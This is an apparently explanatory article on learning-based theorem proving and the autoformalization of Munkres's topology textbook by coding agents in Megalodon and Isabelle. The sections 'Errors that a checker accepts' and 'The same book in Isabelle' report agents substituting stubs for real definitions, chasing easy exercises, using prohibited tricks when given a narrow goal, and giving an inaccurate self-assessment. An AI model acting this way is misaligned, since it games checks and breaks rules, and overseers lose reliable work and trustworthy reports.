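Of the loops that need less computation, the most productive searches for programs that generate number sequences. It uses the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, a public collection of more than 350,000 entries, each giving the beginning of a sequence.

*Alien Coding* (Gauthier, Olšák and Urban, 2023) uses a tiny programming language with the numbers 0, 1 and 2, two variables, basic arithmetic, a condition and three kinds of loop. For the triangular numbers (0, 1, 3, 6, 10, 15, ...), the shortest program adds the whole numbers from 0 to x, and the fastest computes (x × x + x)/2. For x = 3, both give 6.

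The system starts with random programs, which happen to solve a few thousand sequences. From then on, each round has three steps:

1. Train a small translation network on the solved sequences, with the numbers as input and the program as output.
2. Let the network propose 240 programs for every sequence in the encyclopedia, about 84 million in all.
3. Run the programs and compare the results with all the sequences at once, since a program that misses its target may solve another entry. Keep the shortest and the fastest program for each sequence as training data.

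The first version, *Learning Program Synthesis for Integer Sequences from Scratch* (2022), used a different network and solved 27,987 sequences. The longest run in *Alien Coding* solved 78,118 sequences after 190 rounds, which took three months on a server with four graphics processors. By October 2024 the total was about 127,000, and Urban put the electricity bill for reaching it at $1,000 to $3,000.

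Urban was struck that this loop "refuses to plateau", unlike many others. This is partly because people kept improving it. Training a second network alongside the first raised the number of new solutions in round 21 from 272 to 687. In round 159 the researchers gave every program more time to run, and the number rose from 178 to 860.

A network with twice as many units as another was slightly more precise, but the smaller network proposed more programs in the same time and usually found more new solutions. Speed may not be the only reason, because the smaller network was also trained on a different selection of data, which probably made its proposals more varied.

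Unlike a proof, a match with the known terms doesn't guarantee that a program is right. Gauthier and colleagues tested programs on 100 further terms where the encyclopedia had them. Of the programs that finished in time, about 91% of the shortest and 78% of the fastest were still correct. One program the system found identifies primes by testing whether k divides 2ᵏ − 2. This works until k reaches 341, which passes the test but equals 11 × 31.

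### From guessing to proving

To rule out such errors, one can try to prove that two programs for the same sequence always agree. This usually requires mathematical induction, which means showing that a statement holds for 0 and that if it holds for x, it also holds for x + 1. For the triangular numbers, the statement is that the sum up to x equals (x² + x)/2. Adding x + 1 gives ((x + 1)² + (x + 1))/2, so the formula also holds for x + 1. In harder cases, the prover hasn't been given the statement it needs for the induction.

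Gauthier and Urban (2025), in *Learning Conjecturing from Scratch*, built a loop to find these statements. A network proposes them, the prover Z3 tries for a fifth of a second to finish the proof using them, and the shortest successful proposals become training data. The loop solved 5,565 of 16,197 problems. Without its help, three leading provers together solved 2,265 in 60 seconds. Induction rules that the researchers wrote by hand, a stronger baseline, solved 5,079 in total. The loop solved 1,272 problems that these rules missed, and missed 786 that they solved.

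These results are strong evidence that a loop of guessing, checking and learning works, even with small networks. They are weaker evidence for Urban's claim about formal libraries, because neither loop learned from human proofs or programs. People supplied the sequences, and the computer could generate the rest of the training data because checking took little computation.

### Szegedy's path to general AI

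Christian Szegedy, one of the Google researchers behind DeepMath, took almost the opposite view of where training material should come from. In *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (Szegedy, 2019), he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within a decade. He thought the best route was to build a superhuman mathematician by training it on ordinary mathematical text.

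Szegedy shared Urban's goal and his second loop, in which better reasoning and better translation supply each other with data. But he wanted to rely on deep learning and avoid handmade features and special-purpose algorithms, whereas Urban kept conventional provers at the centre of his systems. Szegedy also thought the existing formal libraries were much too small. He argued that without the rest of human mathematics, a system would lack problems to train on, and people would have to formalize every new field for it by hand. If it developed its own concepts instead, it would produce "alien mathematics" that was very hard to decipher. Urban and his colleagues were less worried about this, and used the word "alien" in the title of a paper.

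Szegedy acknowledged that the loop could fail in several ways. The first translator might be too weak to get it started. The loop might get stuck on statements that no prover can settle, or never move from one field of mathematics to another. The translator could also train on its own mistranslations and get steadily worse. A proof checker only partly protects against this, since a mistranslated statement can be true and have a valid proof.

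Szegedy's argument for moving from mathematics to general AI has the same gap as Urban's. He expected a system that can learn any area of mathematics to cope with any science "once they are formalized precisely", which leaves open who or what will do the formalizing. He named software as a promising first application outside mathematics. Programming languages already have exact definitions, so a similar system could write software together with a proof that the software meets its specification.

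### NextReason

NextReason, a European Research Council project from the 2024 call, based in Gothenburg, supports Urban's current work. According to its CORDIS summary, today's main approaches to automated proving are "severely one-sided" because they largely fail to combine learning, reasoning and conjecturing. The project aims to develop networks suited to logic, ways of splitting hard problems, and methods for inventing conjectures, and to build autonomous systems that use all of these on open problems. It also aims to combine learned translation with type checking and theorem proving, the part of autoformalization that the 2018 experiments left for later.

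## A language model and a proof checker formalize a topology textbook

Urban had been testing ChatGPT on a four-page paper. In late 2025 Zar Goertzel, one of his co-authors, finished formalizing that paper with a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run programs. The formalization was about 13,000 lines long in the proof assistant Lean. Goertzel's earlier reports had already prompted Urban to try something much longer, the 241 pages on general topology (spaces and continuous functions) in James Munkres's textbook *Topology*. Urban started on 21 November 2025.

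### One prompt, more than a thousand times

For most of the project, the agent was OpenAI's Codex running ChatGPT 5.2. The checker was Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant based on set theory. Its developer, Chad Brown, also supplied a small library covering basic set theory and the real numbers. Urban removed most of the proofs from this library to keep the file short, but left a few as examples. The work then ran in a loop:

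1. The agent reads a file of rules and writes definitions, theorems and proofs into one long file.
2. It runs Megalodon on that file. If Megalodon prints nothing, every step is correct. Otherwise the agent uses the error message to make repairs.
3. Where a step is too hard, the agent can write "admit", a placeholder that Megalodon accepts, and return to it later.
4. When the agent has been idle for a minute, a script sends it a fixed prompt to read the rules again and keep working.

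Urban estimates that the script sent this prompt 1,000 to 2,000 times in two weeks. By 4 January 2026 the project had produced 160,000 lines and more than 1,500 lemmas and theorems, though significant gaps remained. About 130,000 of those lines came after 22 December. He had moved to a $200-a-month subscription by then, so those two weeks cost him about $100. The bill would have been far higher at metered prices. A usage tool priced one long session at $2,576, rising by about $13 an hour.

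### The Tietze extension theorem

The longest proof was for the Tietze extension theorem. Take a closed part A of a space X, and a continuous function f on A with values between −1 and 1. The theorem says that f extends to a continuous function on all of X with values in the same range, provided X is normal. (In a normal space, any two closed sets with no common point lie inside open sets with no common point.)

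The textbook builds the extension by successive approximation. The points of A where f is at least 1/3 form a closed set, and so do the points where f is at most −1/3. Urysohn's lemma, an earlier theorem, gives a continuous function g₁ on X that equals 1/3 on the first set, −1/3 on the second, and stays between those values everywhere else. On A, g₁ is within 2/3 of f. Applying the same step to the remaining error gives a function g₂, and g₁ + g₂ is within 4/9 of f on A. After n steps the error is at most (2/3)ⁿ.

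After 12 steps the error is below 0.8%, but no finite number of steps guarantees zero error. The proof therefore uses the infinite sum g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + ... and must show that it is continuous. That follows if the partial sums converge uniformly, meaning that their largest distance from the limit, over the whole space, shrinks to zero.

Munkres takes the facts about such sums for granted. The material the agent needed on complete metric spaces comes in section 43, after Tietze's theorem in section 35. So the agent kept constructing the terms one by one, up to the twelfth. In almost four hours the unfinished proof grew from 865 lines to 5,408. Megalodon reported no errors because each new term was correct, and a proof checker does not detect a lack of progress.

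The agent then tried to move the later material forward. Megalodon rejected the change because the material depended on a definition that came later in the file. The agent next moved a larger block, with temporary placeholders for the missing facts, and Megalodon accepted the file. The agent then proved the prerequisites and finished the theorem on the evening of 4 January, after about 20 hours of concentrated work. The proof has 10,369 lines, contains no placeholders and directly uses 36 definitions and 106 other theorems. About 6,000 lines of the term-by-term construction went unused in the proof.

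### Errors that a checker accepts

Megalodon could not detect most of the other problems either. At first the agent sometimes wrote a stub or a special case in place of a general definition, which was dangerous because it might later treat the simplified version as the real one. It tended to work on easy exercises rather than major theorems. Once it went back to an old version of the file and lost 9,000 lines, more than a day's work. Urban then added a rule that it must compare line counts after every backup and justify any decrease. When he told the agent that Urysohn's lemma was its only goal, it began to use prohibited tricks, so he had to remind it that the rules still applied.

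A formalized theorem can also be correctly proved but differ from the one in the book. Munkres proves that the product of finitely many connected spaces is connected, but the Megalodon theorem of the corresponding name covers only two spaces. The general case follows easily by induction, so the difference is mathematically minor. However, when ChatGPT assessed 30 major results, it credited this one with "correct induction on finite products", although the two-space theorem needs no induction. Urban warns that the assessment may contain mistakes.

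The same limit applies to every proof assistant. *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* (Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, November 2026) therefore advises mathematicians to learn to read formal statements, even if an AI writes them.

A Lean proof of a correct formal statement establishes the theorem, but it does not support a written proof that uses a different argument. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared OpenAI's written proof about the equations of fluid flow with its Lean version and concluded that the two arguments do not correspond.

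### The same book in Isabelle

Between 2 March and 3 April 2026, Urban and three colleagues had coding agents formalize the book again, this time in Isabelle, one of the most mature proof assistants. *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL* (Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues, 2026) reports 85,472 lines and 806 proved results after 24 active days, with no placeholders left. ChatGPT 5.2 did the first part, and Claude Opus 4.6 did the rest. The Claude part would have cost $8,895 at list prices, but it cost about $160 with a subscription.

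The main change in method was to rely much more on Isabelle's hammer, Sledgehammer. The agent wrote only the outline of a proof, with a placeholder at every step. Sledgehammer then tried to prove each step and converted what the provers found into proofs that Isabelle could check. If it failed, the agent divided the step into smaller ones. The team adopted this method after repeated trouble with agents that inserted powerful proof commands and left Isabelle searching for minutes. They revised the rules eight times. In the Claude phase, a script sent 83% of the prompts, but people still had to intervene 129 times. Of those interventions, 59 were corrections, such as "please stop jumping around looking for low hanging fruit".

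The main proof of Tietze's theorem takes 324 lines in Isabelle, but the whole section, with its helper lemmas, takes 3,597. Counting only the main proof therefore makes the contrast with Megalodon look greater than it is. Isabelle's standard library also supplied mathematical analysis that the Megalodon agent had to build itself.

Bryant and colleagues call the pair of projects "perhaps the cleanest cross-system comparison" so far because both used the same textbook and prompting script, but too much else differed for the comparison to isolate a cause. Isabelle had the larger library and the better hammer, and the Isabelle project used a newer model, which removed the last 51 placeholders. People also supervised the Isabelle project more closely, and it mostly left out the exercises that the Megalodon version included. To measure what the hammer contributed, somebody would have to run the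 same model in Isabelle with the hammer switched off.

Human reviewers examined a version from 31 March and found the most serious problem in the definition of a topology. A topology on a set X is a collection of subsets of X, called open sets, that satisfies certain conditions. The agent's definition did not require the open sets to be subsets of X, so the collection of ∅, {0}, {1} and {0, 1} counted as a topology on {0}, although 1 is not in {0}.

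The reviewers concluded that no proved theorem was wrong. The loose definition is harmless in a theorem's assumptions, because the theorem then covers all real topologies and some spurious ones. In a conclusion, it makes the theorem weaker than it looks. The reviewers also found a lemma labeled with one of Munkres's numbers that only restated a definition, and noted that Theorem 28.2 and the section on nets were missing. "Complete" here means that every statement in the file has a proof, but the file does not include every statement in the book. The reviewers thought an expert could repair the weaknesses in days rather than weeks.

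### How the forecasts turned out

Urban ended his January report by guessing that "most of (reasonably written) math textbooks and papers" might be formalized in 2026. This was close to what the technology became able to do. *Autoformalization is now very easy* (Armstrong, 2026) describes formalizing several pieces of research on fluid flow and diffusion within two or three weeks, at up to 48 hours each. One was a 145-page paper that Armstrong had written with a co-author, which took about 36 hours and 270,000 lines. Liehr and colleagues had needed special workflows in February and March, but by November they could offer a basic set of prompts for any paper under 150 pages that relies on nothing outside Mathlib, Lean's main library.

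The hard theorems in *AutoformBench* (Cabannes, 2026) resemble Tietze's theorem. *AutoformBench* tested leading models on 341 theorems from 24 advanced sources, with the written proofs provided. Success depended less on the field of mathematics than on whether a model could build the definitions and lemmas that the library lacked.

The guess has not come true as a forecast of how much mathematics people would actually have formalized by the end of the year. In October, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues were still discussing a general effort as a proposal in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026). They were sympathetic to it but worried about calls to formalize everything as fast as possible, which they thought would more likely do lasting damage than merely waste resources. The weak definitions in the Isabelle project are a small example of this risk, since later work may build on them.

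Urban's older forecasts were too cautious. Software was formalizing research papers 13 years before his deadline for parsing textbook statements. *Formalize everything, now!* (Asher, 2026) reports that an AI system formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in September 2026, 24 years earlier than Urban guessed. This doesn't show whether his separate guess about a fully automatic proof is right. Such a proof is harder because formalization can follow a proof that people already have.

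### Is this the loop Urban had argued for?

In MaLARea, each new proof helped to retrain the program that chose the premises for later ones. The topology project did not retrain ChatGPT on its proofs, but accumulated text in a library, the agent's notes, the session history and the rules, which had reached their fourteenth version. Urban therefore did some of the learning himself, by turning each new failure into an instruction. Twice the session history grew too large for the session to continue, and he replaced it with a copy from 18 December, losing whatever the agent had picked up in the session since then.

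Automated provers also played a smaller role than in his earlier systems. Megalodon's hammer helped little because it could not select premises or turn the provers' results into Megalodon proofs. The Isabelle project came closer to the combination Urban had advocated, using a language model for the structure of a proof and automated deduction for its steps.

ChatGPT was trained mostly on ordinary text and code, with very little Megalodon. Urban concludes that successful formalization does not require a popular proof assistant. His result also suggests that a system can learn a formal language from a few examples and many error messages, without training on a large library in that language. Formal training data may still be necessary, because the model may have carried over skills from Lean and Isabelle code online.

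In the later paper, Urban and his co-authors say they think the agent tended to insert proof commands too early because existing Isabelle proofs are full of them. They suggest training a language model on a version of the libraries with those commands removed. They offer this as a counterexample to the idea that predicting text is all a system needs. The suggestion is also a return to Urban's older practice of choosing training data to suit the prover.

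*AIProver* (Ganesh, 2026) describes a system that does retrain its language model. Its checkers test whether a proof is valid and whether its statement keeps the original meaning. The results are used to train an open model and to change the program that decides how the model uses its tools. The system's material includes both the Mizar library and Mathlib. With four attempts per problem, this training raised the share of correct formalizations from 15.7% to 36.7%. That was still below the score of the coding agent Claude Code, which uses a larger general model and reached 41.9% without this training and 79.8% with AIProver as an add-on.

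| System | Main training material | What writes the proof | What a success changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaLARea and ENIGMA | Formal proofs | An automated prover with learned guidance | The guidance, through retraining |
| Megalodon project | Mostly ordinary text and code | A language model | The library and the agent's notes |
| Isabelle project | Mostly ordinary text and code | A language model for structure, automated provers for steps | The library and the agent's notes |
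| AIProver | Ordinary text and code, then formal libraries | A language model | During training, the model and its tool-using program |

### Checking during the search or after it

Urban gives deduction a role throughout the search for a proof. A language model can instead find the whole argument in ordinary language, to be formalized afterwards, if at all. This approach has also worked. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs in ordinary language.

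In January 2026 GPT-5.2 Pro supplied an informal argument for problem 728 on a list of questions from the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, turned it into a Lean proof. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes this as the first recognized case of an AI system autonomously solving an Erdős problem with no earlier solution known. The problem was minor, and the proof used known methods. Late checking can still expose mistakes. *LeanMarathon* (2026) reports that agents formalizing another Erdős result found an estimate in their working plan that was false as written and in some cases reduced to 1 ≤ 0.

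In *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) ran an agent on 353 open Erdős problems and solved nine, at a few hundred dollars per solution. During the search, the agent's language model writes a partial proof, Lean checks it, and a separate trained system called AlphaProof tries to fill the gaps. The agent makes many such attempts and develops the most promising ones.

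Problem 125 shows what the feedback does. Let A be the set of numbers whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, ...), and let B be the set of numbers whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, ...). The problem is whether the sums of a member of A and a member of B make up at least some fixed positive fraction of the whole numbers up to N, for all large N. The agent guessed that they don't and reduced the proof to a few lemmas, but AlphaProof failed on the central one. The agent then split that lemma into parts, first looking for powers of 3 and 4 that nearly coincide and then showing that the sums leave large gaps at those sizes. After further revisions, AlphaProof proved every part.

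Tsoukalas and colleagues later tried simpler agents on the nine solved problems. One that only alternated between the language model and Lean, without AlphaProof or competing attempts, also solved all nine. It cost two to five times as much on two of the hardest problems but was cheaper on most of the others they compared. AlphaProof alone solved none, and the simple agent also solved none when it used smaller language models. A strong general model with a checker can therefore replace much of the specialized system. The researchers credit both better language models and Lean's feedback, but how much Lean contributes is less clear because every language-model agent they compared had it available during the search.

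On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He found it with Claude over months of repeated, expert-guided work. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Konstantin Kakaes of *Quanta Magazine* contrasted this work with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of them from a single prompt.

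The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day, after several independent programs had checked it. The theorem was unlikely to be misstated, because experts had already vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis and two tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement.

The certificate covers only the finished proof, so it doesn't show how far Lean guided the search. But a checker was indispensable at the end, because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, far more than any referee could read. For that reason Alpöge released only the Lean code. Rubinstein (2026) began a readable guide, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, with the help of three AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November reduced the proof's main inequality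 to thirteen hypotheses but did not yet prove any of them outright.
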